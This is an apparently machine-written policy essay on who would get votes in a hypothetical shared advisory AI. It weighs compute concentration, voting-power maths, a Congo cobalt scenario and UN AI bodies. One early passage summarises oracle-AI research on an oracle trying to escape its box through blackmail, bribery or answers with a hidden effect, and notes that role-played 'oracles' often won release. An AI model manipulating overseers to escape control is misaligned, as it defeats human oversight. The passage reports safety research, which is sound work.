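# Who would have a vote in a shared advisory AI: non-member states and the Global South

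## What a shared advisory AI is and what its owners would decide

A shared advisory AI would be a superhuman AI that answers questions but does not act for itself, and that several states own and control together. Its owners, which might include companies, would form a consortium. States in the consortium would be members, and all other states non-members. Neither such an AI nor such a consortium exists in December 2026. The idea belongs to a group of related proposals for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Several of these proposals would give each member votes in proportion to the money or computing power ("compute") it contributes.

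Most countries have little of either. The shortage is worst in the Global South, a political rather than geographical term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The design of a consortium would determine whether these countries help run the world's most capable AI or only live with what others do with it.

### Advisors and agents

Older research calls an AI that only answers questions an oracle. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) roughly defines an oracle as a powerful system that developers confine, or "box", so that it can affect the outside world only by answering questions over a single output channel. An AI agent takes actions to reach a goal. It plans the steps, runs programs, uses websites and other software, checks the result and continues, often without a person approving each step. If asked how to reorganise a port, an oracle would give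 a plan, but an agent might also start carrying it out, for example by rebooking the cranes.

Researchers took up oracles for their safety. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) argues that an oracle can affect the world only through its user, which removes some of the dangers of a superintelligent system that acts on its own. But an oracle could manipulate the user through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* therefore models the worst case, an oracle that aims to escape, whether by blackmail, bribery or answers with a hidden effect. It also mentions informal games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle's player won release surprisingly often. One remedy is to restrict the oracle's answers, in the extreme case to "yes" and "no", which makes it safer but much less useful.

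*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a modern version of this idea, called "Scientist AI". One way its designers would keep it from becoming an agent is to fix a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the real world. They also want it to monitor AI agents by computing the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, then allowing or blocking the action according to "our risk tolerances". In that role it would come close to acting rather than advising, since its answer would take effect without a person's decision. Management would set the tolerances in a company, and whoever holds the votes would set them in a consortium.

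The strongest models of December 2026 work as agents and belong to companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A shared advisory AI would instead give advice and be jointly owned. The policy literature already discusses joint ownership. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) list a joint AI megaproject among the things governments could do with compute, though they disagree among themselves about which of the listed options are desirable.

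### Six decisions

Limiting an AI to answers leaves its owners plenty to decide. A consortium would have to settle at least these matters:

1. Who joins. The founders could admit any state that pays, or vote on each applicant. They would also have to decide whether companies can be members.
2. Who may ask. The right could stop at member governments, extend to their firms and universities, or reach outsiders for a fee. Answering uses up computing time, so someone must also decide whose questions go first.
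3. Which questions the advisor refuses. Weapon designs are the easy case. A question with a lawful purpose and a loser in another country is much harder.
4. Who sees the answers: the asker, all members or everybody. Publishing them is the cheapest way to include outsiders, and a reckless way to handle an answer that would help an attacker.
5. Who pays, in money, chips or electricity, and who keeps what the answers earn.
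6. Who may change the rules, including the rules on the other five points.

A non-member has reason to care about the sixth point even if it likes how the others are currently decided. If the members can rewrite the charter among themselves, they can end a promise of free answers to poor countries whenever they want.

Access means receiving the advisor's answers, while voice means taking part in the decisions above. A health ministry outside the consortium might ask the advisor about malaria for twenty years, free of charge, and have no say in whether the service continues. A small member might have a vote on every decision but too few laboratories to make much use of the answers.

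Someone who favours a small consortium can argue that poor countries need access to the advisor rather than a seat on its board, because answers about malaria can help cure people and every extra voter slows decisions that may be urgent. This argument is strong when the advisor's answers help whoever receives them. It is much weaker when an answer given to one country harms another, because the harmed country can't undo the damage by getting answers of its own.

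### Who has the compute and the capital

Sastry and colleagues favour regulating AI through compute because authorities can detect compute, measure it and keep people from using it, and because very few firms supply the chips. The same properties make compute a convenient basis for votes, since a consortium can count the chips that each state contributes.

On that basis most states would contribute almost nothing. *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI, estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18 per cent or so is spread across all other countries, including rich ones.

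AI compute is also concentrated when counted by owner. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. So even the United States government could not simply hand this compute to a consortium. It would have to buy the chips, compel their owners or bring the companies in as members, which is why company membership is listed under the first decision above.

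Money for AI is also unevenly spread. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, more than ten times the annual economic output of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index figures repeated on the anonymous web page *US vs China*. These figures leave out state funding, so they are weak evidence of how much the Chinese government could contribute.

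Many countries have no AI data centres. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins described governments that treat compute as a strategic resource in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, and later counted the countries that offer it. They found AI data centres in only 32 countries, with more than 150 having virtually none, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the figure as 33, of which 24 had hardware for training AI models and nine had only hardware for running finished ones. Either way, South Africa was the only host in Africa and Brazil the only one in South America.

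These counts cover only the public cloud, meaning computers that companies rent out to customers, so they exclude machines that a university or an army owns. They also count sites, not chips. ITPro reported that the United States had 26 sites and China 22, which is close, whereas Epoch AI's figures for the two countries are 72 and 10 per cent.

According to the World Bank, middle-income countries other than China and India held 1 per cent of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers in June 2025, although they had 15 per cent of world output and 48 per cent of world population. High-income countries held 97 per cent of the capacity. That probably overstates their share, since it leaves only 3 per cent for China and all other countries combined, and Epoch AI's estimate for China alone is three times as high. The 1 per cent figure is harder to dismiss. If votes were allocated by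 compute, nearly half the world's people would have almost none, though other rules, such as votes by population, would reverse the result.

Countries without data centres can already rent compute abroad, but renting gives them no say in how it is run. The NZ Herald reported that some officials have become alarmed at how dependent renting makes their countries on foreign companies and governments. Lehdonvirta compared the likely influence of compute producers with that of oil producers, who also control something others cannot do without.

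Today's shares of compute would also change. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If that pace continued, the world's compute at a consortium's founding would be less than a tenth of the total two years later. Votes that the founders fixed by compute would soon be out of date.

### The cobalt question

Suppose the consortium exists and the Democratic Republic of the Congo is not a member. A member state asks the advisor for a cheap substitute for cobalt, a metal used in lithium-ion batteries and jet engine alloys, and the advisor finds one that works. Billions of people may get cheaper batteries, but the Congo loses a market for its cobalt, even though nobody set out to harm it.

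A member would have good reason to ask. *Cobalt*, a US Geological Survey (USGS) data sheet (Ewing, 2026), estimates that the Congo mined about 230,000 of the world's 310,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, or 73 per cent. Indonesia came second with 14 per cent. The Cobalt Institute, an industry body, gives lower tonnages in its *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026) but the same 73 per cent share for the Congo.

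The Congolese government has begun to use this position. It banned cobalt exports in February 2025 to lift a depressed price, and in October it replaced the ban with quotas of at most 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027. The world price rose from $21,700 a tonne in February to $51,900 in December, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Data Dashboard*. Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026) reported that the country's regulator decided in June 2026 to take back unused quotas and give them to a state-controlled entity.

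The Congo would lose roughly an eighth to a sixth of its income from goods exports. Mining brings in about 95 per cent of the country's exports, according to USGS's *Congo (Kinshasa)*, but most of that is copper. For 2024, the last year before the ban, the IMF's *Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) gives goods exports of $34.9 billion and an average cobalt export price of $19,180 a tonne. At that price, the 226,000 tonnes that Ewing reports for the year would be worth about $4.3 billion, or 12 per cent of goods exports, if the Congo sold everything it mined. IISD's *Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026), a profile from a sustainable development institute, uses a higher price and values the year's cobalt at $5.8 billion and its copper at $30.5 billion, which would raise cobalt's share to about a sixth.

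The quotas make the current share less certain. Exporting the full 2026 quota would earn about $2.4 billion at the IMF's projected export price and about $5 billion at the December 2025 market price. That is 6 to 12 per cent of the goods exports the IMF expects for the year, so about a tenth of export income is a reasonable estimate of what is at stake.

Congolese mines would still have copper to sell, because they dig it out of the same ore as cobalt. The advisor might also only speed up a loss of cobalt sales that was coming anyway, since Ewing notes that cobalt-free batteries based on iron and phosphorus already have a significant share of the market in China. But a faster loss would matter a great deal to the treasury, because mining and oil supplied about two-fifths of government revenue in 2024, by the IMF's figures. The Congo has 112.8 million people and a yearly output of $88.7 billion,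 and more than four-fifths of its people live in extreme poverty, according to the World Bank's *Democratic Rep. of Congo* (2026). It is hard to say how many households would feel the loss directly, because estimates of mining's share of jobs run from the World Bank's 2.5 per cent to the USGS's 20 per cent.

Access would not help the Congo here, because it could receive the recipe for the substitute on the same day as everyone else and still lose its buyers. A say in the third, fourth or fifth decision would help. A veto seems too much to ask, since almost every useful invention hurts someone who sells the product it replaces. But a Congolese delegate could press for advance notice, a delay long enough for the country to adjust its budget, or a share of what the substitute saves its users.

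Without a delegate, the Congo would depend on members whose interests happened to match its own. China might be one if it were a member, since Chinese firms and their joint ventures did most to expand Congolese cobalt mining. But China also consumes more cobalt than any other country, which gives it a reason to want the substitute. Its vote would depend on how it weighed the interests of its battery makers against those of its mining companies.

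## One vote per state, per person or per contribution

If the Democratic Republic of the Congo joined the consortium, its influence on decisions like the cobalt one would depend on how the members divided the votes. Each state could have one vote, or votes in proportion to its population or its contributions of money or compute. The founders could also use gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, as a measure of what each state can afford to pay. Many existing bodies mix these rules.

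### Seven countries under four rules

The table shows each country's percentage of the votes if all 193 member states of the United Nations joined.

| Country | One vote per state | By population | By GDP | By compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 4.2 | 26 | 72 |
| China | 0.5 | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| Germany | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 | under 5 |
| India | 0.5 | 18 | 3–4 | under 5 |
| Nigeria | 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.3 | close to 0 |
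| DR Congo | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.07 | close to 0 |
| Tuvalu | 0.5 | 0.0001 | under 0.0001 | close to 0 |

The population column uses UN projections for 2026 and the GDP column uses IMF estimates at market exchange rates, both rounded. *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* quotes an IMF forecast of $126.3 trillion for world output this year, and the Congo's GDP of $88.7 billion is 0.07 per cent of that.

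The compute column is rougher. The American and Chinese figures are Epoch AI's estimates of compute added since 2022. The figures for Germany and India are only upper limits. They come from MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank newsletter that puts the whole European Union below 5 per cent and all countries outside the EU, the United States and China at 5 per cent combined. These limits may be slightly too low, because Epoch AI's newer estimate is higher for the rest of the world. Nigeria and the Congo have no public-cloud AI data centres, according to the Oxford count that ITPro reported.

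The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets its largest share of votes when they are allocated by population, because it is one of the twenty most populous countries. That share is almost three times what it would have with equal votes, and twenty times what it would have by GDP. India also gets a far larger share by population than by GDP, while China's share is about the same under either.

Each column also depends on how it is measured. Using purchasing power instead of market exchange rates would roughly double India's share of GDP and put China ahead of the United States. Compute is even harder to measure. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their total performance, because its chips are weaker, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought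 the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The Chinese government would have to acknowledge these chips to receive votes for them.

The founders would also have to decide which country gets credit for a data centre's compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not determine who owns or uses it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. If votes went to the operator's home country, the American share would rise well above 72 per cent, and some countries that had paid for power lines and land would get nothing. Counting by company headquarters also has a defect. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found that Swiss-based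 companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while only one position is on Swiss territory. Vietnam-based companies hold one, while four are on Vietnamese territory. The report adds that neither a company's headquarters nor an activity's location proves that a government controls the activity.

### Votes and voting power

A country's share of the votes can differ greatly from its influence on the results. Suppose a consortium has three members, A with 52 votes, B with 25 and C with 23. If a simple majority is enough, A decides every vote, and B and C have no influence.

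The Banzhaf index measures voting power. The British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose worked it out in 1946, but hardly anyone noticed until the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965, according to *Voting in the European Union* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2004). The calculation covers every possible group of members with enough votes to win. A member is "critical" to a winning group if the group would lose without it. A member's index is the number of groups to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

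Under simple majority, the winning groups are A alone, A with B, A with C, and all three. A is critical in all four, and B and C are critical in none, so the index is 100 per cent for A and zero for the others.

Now suppose that decisions need two thirds of the votes. A can no longer win alone. The winning groups are A with B (77 votes), A with C (75) and all three (100). A is critical in all three groups, while B and C are each critical only when paired with A alone. A therefore has three of the five critical positions, or 60 per cent, and B and C have one each, or 20 per cent, although B has two more votes than C.

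The index can also change unexpectedly as the threshold rises. At 76 per cent, A and B can still win together, but A and C fall one vote short, so A and B each have half the power and C has none. At 80 per cent, winning requires all three members, so each has a third of the power, even though A has 52 votes and C has 23. A small member negotiating to join a consortium should therefore check the threshold as carefully as its number of votes.

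From 1958 to 1972, for example, the Council of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, gave four votes each to France, Germany and Italy, two each to Belgium and the Netherlands, and one to Luxembourg. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome, even though it had a quarter of Germany's votes with about one two-hundredth of its population. All the other countries had even numbers of votes, so their votes could never add up to exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have been decisive. Życzkowski and Słomczyński note that Luxembourg received two votes after the Community's first enlargement.

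If votes followed compute, the United States would have 72 per cent of them and, like A, could pass any decision alone under a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. Every other country in the table would have a Banzhaf index of zero. Raising the threshold to 75 per cent would end that, but no decision could pass without American support. The United States would go from "dictator" to "vetoer", in the terms used in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025).

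The Banzhaf index treats every group of yes-voters as equally likely, although some states nearly always vote together. Allies can gain a lot of power by doing so. If B and C voted as one bloc of 48 under the two-thirds rule, neither the bloc nor A could win without the other. The bloc would have half the power, compared with a combined 40 per cent for B and C when they vote separately. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues propose an index that accounts for such alliances, and warn that no single index suits every case. The Banzhaf index is best for showing what the rules make possible before anyone knows which states will vote together.

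### Mixed rules

The best-known mixture today is a double majority, which requires a proposal to win two separate counts. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states pass laws, a proposal needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the states, and those states must have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, about 80 per cent of EU legislation passes this way. Three more details would matter in a consortium:

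- At least four states must oppose a proposal to block it, so three large countries can't stop everyone else.
- Abstaining counts as voting no.
- A proposal that does not come from the European Commission, the EU's executive, or from its foreign policy chief needs 72 per cent of the states instead of 55.

A double majority of states and population favours large countries in the population count and small ones in the count of states, so medium-sized countries can lose voting power. Życzkowski and Słomczyński compared the EU's old system of negotiated weights with a draft double majority, which had slightly lower thresholds than today's. Under the draft, Germany's Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, rose from 8.6 to 13.4 per cent, Poland's fell from 8.1 to 6.7, and Denmark's hardly changed.

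Poland wanted a different rule, under which a country's voting weight grows with the square root of its population. Sweden had already argued for this rule in the treaty negotiations of 2000, according to VoxEU's *Poland's square root ness*. Penrose had proposed it in 1946 for the UN General Assembly, when he hoped that the UN would become a kind of federal world government, according to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*.

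Penrose wanted every citizen of every country to have the same chance of affecting the final result. That chance depends on how likely the citizen is to decide the vote at home and how likely the country is to decide the vote in the council. If everyone in a country of N voters votes at random, the chance that one voter breaks a tie is about √(2/(πN)), which shrinks with the square root of N. In a country with four times as many people, each person is half as likely to decide the vote at home, so the country needs only twice the power in the council to compensate. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) sets out this argument and adds that square-root weights only approximate the ideal distribution of power, because a country's voting weight is not the same as its power.

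India has about 13 times as many people as the Congo and would have about 3.6 times as many votes under Penrose's rule. It has around 150,000 times as many people as Tuvalu and would have nearly 400 times as many votes. The threshold for passing a decision also affects how closely each country's power matches its weight. For the EU's 25 members in 2004, Życzkowski and Słomczyński calculated that a threshold of 62 per cent would bring the two closest. *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (2018) calls the combination of square-root weights and a matching threshold the Jagiellonian Compromise. The EU adopted the double majority instead.

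The weakest part of the square-root rule is the assumption that people vote at random and independently of each other. Real voters are influenced by the same newspapers, parties and recessions, so their votes are correlated. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* shows that the rule minimises the expected gap between the council's vote and the popular vote if voters are independent, and then examines what happens when they are not. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* tested the random-voting model on American and European elections and rejected it. The chance of casting a decisive vote was roughly inversely proportional to population, rather than to its square root, which favours giving countries votes in proportion to population. The rule has a more basic problem in a world body, because some governments do not hold competitive elections. Their citizens have no chance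 of deciding the vote at home, and giving their country more weight in the council cannot make up for that.

### Who could pass or block the cobalt decision

Suppose all 193 states have joined, the advisor has found its cobalt substitute, and a member proposes to publish the recipe immediately, with no payment to the Congo. The recipe stays secret unless the proposal passes.

With one vote per state, it takes 97 states to pass the proposal by simple majority. The Congo could try to rally the other African states, but Africa has only 54 votes. If the proposal needed a two-thirds majority, 65 states could block it, and Africa would be 11 votes short.

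If votes were weighted by population, the seven largest countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil) could barely pass the proposal by simple majority. Under a two-thirds rule, China and India together would have nearly 35 per cent of the votes, enough to block it. Africa has about 19 per cent of the world's people, so the Congo could block it if all of Africa and either China or India sided with it.

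If votes were weighted by GDP, the United States and China would have about 43 per cent between them. They could block a decision that required two-thirds, but they would need the support of a few more rich countries to reach even a simple majority. All of Africa would have about 3 per cent, so the Congo's neighbours would be little help. If votes were weighted by compute, the United States could pass the proposal alone under either threshold.

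Under the EU Council's rule, the proposal would need 107 states with 65 per cent of the world's people. China, India, the Congo and any fourth state could block it. India and the African states could also block it without China. If the consortium copied the EU's requirement of 72 per cent of states for proposals that come from members rather than staff, such a proposal would need 139 states, and the 54 African states could block it with one other country.

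This changes if the recipe goes out automatically unless the members vote to delay it. The Congo would need a winning majority to delay the release, and a blocking share would not help. Under the EU's rule, a bloc of four could stop a harmful proposal, but a delay would be very hard to pass. So a country in the Congo's position should care at least as much about what happens when no proposal passes as about its share of the votes.

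### The case for each rule

One vote per state suits a body whose decisions can damage any state, and it is the only rule that gives Tuvalu any real influence. Its worst flaw is that a majority of states can represent a small minority of people. The 97 least populous UN members, a majority, have less than 5 per cent of the world's population, and a two-thirds majority could have under a tenth. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* makes the same criticism of the UN General Assembly and the US Senate. Small states seldom vote as a bloc, since countries like Luxembourg and Sierra Leone have little in common besides their size. But a few of them could sell their votes cheaply to a large country that needs a majority.

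Votes by population treat people as equals, which is the strongest argument for any of these rules if the advisor's answers affect everyone. But governments would cast the votes. China's 17 per cent would belong to a government that its people did not choose in competitive elections. India's elected government would cast all of the country's 18 per cent, including the share of people who voted against it. A consortium could let countries split their votes between government and opposition, but governments would have to agree, and most would have no reason to.

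Contributors have a practical objection to both rules. The United States has 72 per cent of the compute but would get 0.5 per cent of the votes under one vote per state and about 4 per cent under one vote per person. It could refuse to join and build its own advisor, or let its companies do so. Congo might then have a vote on a much weaker machine, while the one that finds a substitute for cobalt is run elsewhere by people who are not accountable to Kinshasa. This is a strong argument for giving contributors some protection, but a much weaker one for letting them decide everything, since a veto over their own money and chips would already protect them from being outvoted on those.

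Votes by contribution give the largest contributors a reason to join and to keep paying, and the IMF broadly works this way. They also let rich countries buy authority over people who have no realistic way to regain it. Compute is a particularly poor basis for votes, because it partly depends on policy in the countries that already lead. 何 reports that American export controls affect how the world's AI capacity is distributed and help explain why China has so little high-end compute. The United States could therefore reduce another member's votes by refusing to sell it chips. Votes based on compute would also favour the United States more over time, as it took 78 per cent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026.

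Basing votes on GDP would make them harder to manipulate and slower to change, but it would give rich countries more votes whether or not they pay. A consortium that did this would have to tie votes to dues and suspend the votes of members that fell behind on payments.

A double majority of states and contributions would answer the worst objections to each rule. With the EU's thresholds, the United States could not publish the cobalt recipe without 106 other states, and no group of small states could use American compute against American wishes. Some international funds already require separate majorities of donors and recipients. The drawback is that fewer proposals pass. In the three-member example, half of all possible groups can pass a decision by simple majority, three in eight at two thirds, and only one in eight at 80 per cent. In the old European Community, where a decision needed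 12 votes out of 17, 14 of the 64 possible groups could pass one. Passing fewer proposals is acceptable when the decision is whether to publish a recipe that can wait a few months, but it would be dangerous if the advisor had found a flaw in the world's banking software and the members had to agree on whom to warn.

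## The United Nations' count of states absent from AI governance

The voting rules above help only states that are admitted, and most states have had no part in drafting the main international texts on AI. The usual evidence is a count in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres chose the body's 39 experts to advise on international AI governance. They sampled seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none.

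### How the body counted

The seven initiatives were:

- the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the drafting group for an AI convention at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (2022)
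- a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, in Britain (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second summit (2024)

A state counted as a party if it had endorsed the text itself or, in the wording of slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, co-signed it. Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough, so the EU's signature on a declaration did not count for a member country that had not signed. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined every initiative. Another 68 countries had joined at least one, 44 of them only one or two.

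| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

According to the slides, nine of the 118 absent states were among the world's top 60 AI nations. So most of the absent states had little AI of their own, but these nine were left out for some other reason.

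### How much the figures show

No more than seven states could have joined all seven initiatives, because one initiative was a G7 statement signed only by the G7's seven members. Two other states joined the remaining six. Without the G7 statement in the sample, nine states would have joined every initiative. The number that joined none would still be 118, because every G7 country also joined at least one other initiative.

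The choice of initiatives also affects the regional pattern. The body left out regional initiatives, such as those of the African Union, but included the Council of Europe's convention because the United States, Japan and several other non-European states took part in the drafting. This gave nearly every European state credit for an initiative. San Marino counts as a participant in AI governance, while an African state would get no credit for helping to write an African Union strategy.

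The body also excluded three UN texts, the 2021 UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and said so in a footnote. Later versions of the claim often drop this qualification. For example, Lennon wrote in the UN News article *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* that the 118 were not parties to "any of the significant" international initiatives.

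Signing a declaration is different from having a vote. The Bletchley Declaration is not binding and created no board, so it gave no vote to Nigeria, which signed it, or to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which did not. China joined only two of the seven initiatives, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration, far fewer than Canada and Italy, despite its much greater AI capacity. The count measures whom governments invited when they drafted texts. This is useful because drafters can influence a text, but it is weak evidence about who controls AI.

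The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Adding that declaration to the sample would cut the number of states in every initiative from seven to at most five, although nobody had excluded the two countries. A year later, at the New Delhi summit, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

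Counting signatures of the finished Council of Europe convention, instead of membership in its drafting group, would also produce an odd result. The EU signed the convention, but under the UN body's rule its signature would not count for France, Germany or Italy unless they had also signed separately. The number of states in no initiative would fall to zero if the sample included UN resolutions that all members adopted by consensus. Including China's World AI Cooperation Organization would also change the results.

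### The case for including more states

The advisory body accepted that early initiatives could be selective, because governments were still experimenting and competing over norms. It argued that selectivity becomes harder to justify as AI governance matures, partly because AI affects everyone. The United Nations press release *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) warned that a few companies in a few countries could impose AI's effects on most people "without their having any say".

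The body's best evidence for this was that the agendas of the major initiatives rarely included some subjects that matter to under-represented regions, including access to compute, the governance of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict. The body took this as a sign that the choice of participants affects what gets discussed. That is plausible, but it does not show that the missing states would have changed the outcome.

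The body also argued that rules work better if every state accepts them. A ban on some use of AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, would be enforceable only with worldwide support. But the body acknowledged in a footnote that the most advanced systems, arguably the most important ones to control, are becoming more expensive. If only a few countries can afford to build them, they could agree on limits without the rest. A consortium could likewise run a shared advisory AI without the consent of Tuvalu or the Congo. It would need wider support once other countries could build something similar cheaply. Until then, the case for giving non-members a vote depends much more on fairness than on effectiveness.

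### What the body recommended

The body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund for AI, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. None would give a state a vote on what an AI company builds. The body considered stronger institutions that could monitor and enforce rules, but concluded that the case for them had not yet been made and that they would first need a treaty. It added that this conclusion could change if the risks became more acute.

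The fund comes closest to offering poor countries something material. It would help them obtain compute, data and models, and the body estimated that it needed $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions. That is at most about a thousandth of the world's annual capital spending on AI. The body said the fund aimed to "put a floor under the AI divide" but would not guarantee access to advanced compute.

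Days after the report came out, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to the panel and the dialogue. On the fund, they only asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing.

### The scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the panel and the dialogue. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025. The resolution created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

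The Secretary-General proposes the panel's members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. He must balance regions and genders, consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, and choose no more than two people with the same nationality or affiliation. The United States, despite its lead in compute, can therefore supply at most 5 per cent of the panel. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first two are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

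Guterres selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The United States then asked for a recorded vote on the list, held in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated. The other 72 member states did not vote.

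The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China, Newsday reported. If the Assembly had allocated votes by compute, the United States could have rejected the list on its own. Its objection to a panel that only writes reports suggests it might also oppose a consortium in which all 193 states vote, though a later American government might take a different view.

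The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covered seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. The panel warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. It works from existing research, and the resolution gives it no power to inspect models or demand documents. If a consortium published nothing about its advisor, the panel would have very little to assess.

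### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to all UN member states as well as companies, researchers and campaign groups. The United States was absent from its launch in New York in September 2025, where China warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

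The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. About 30 member states therefore did not attend, far fewer than the 118 the UN counted as absent from AI governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations attended. Governments made statements, the panel presented its report and participants held thematic discussions.

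UN agencies also launched an expanded online directory of their AI work. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the last plenary, a UNESCO official counted 623 initiatives, of which only 87 involved more than one UN body, and cited this as a reason for the agencies to work together more.

The session produced a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They found agreement on four broad points, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office:

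1. AI could do much for development, provided that countries build their own capacity as well as gaining access.
2. Gaps in compute, data and skills still affect which countries can develop and govern AI.
3. AI governance must protect human rights, and children in particular.
4. No government or company can govern AI alone.

The third point hides a disagreement among delegations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, examined their statements and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights. The statements of Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China, which represents most developing countries, did not mention human rights. According to the analysis, the one theme that delegations shared and that could lead to real commitments was universal access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on it.

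Access is easier for leading countries to offer because they keep control. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as dependent on technology that they neither develop nor fully control, with a hard choice between closed American systems and open-weight Chinese models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. More access could leave them just as dependent. In its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, asked the session for financing and measurable progress. The Dialogue has no budget for either. The resolution directs the UN to support it within existing resources and encourages voluntary donations.

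The Dialogue cannot make rules, and neither it nor the panel may deal with military AI. The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, will try to agree with governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact, where the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue.

Neither body can make any of the six decisions a consortium would face, from admitting members to changing the charter. Every state can vote on who sits on the panel, but not on what any AI does. The Dialogue could still be useful to non-members, for example if a consortium agreed to report to it each year and answer questions there. Nothing in the resolution could require this, however.

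### Influence without the technology

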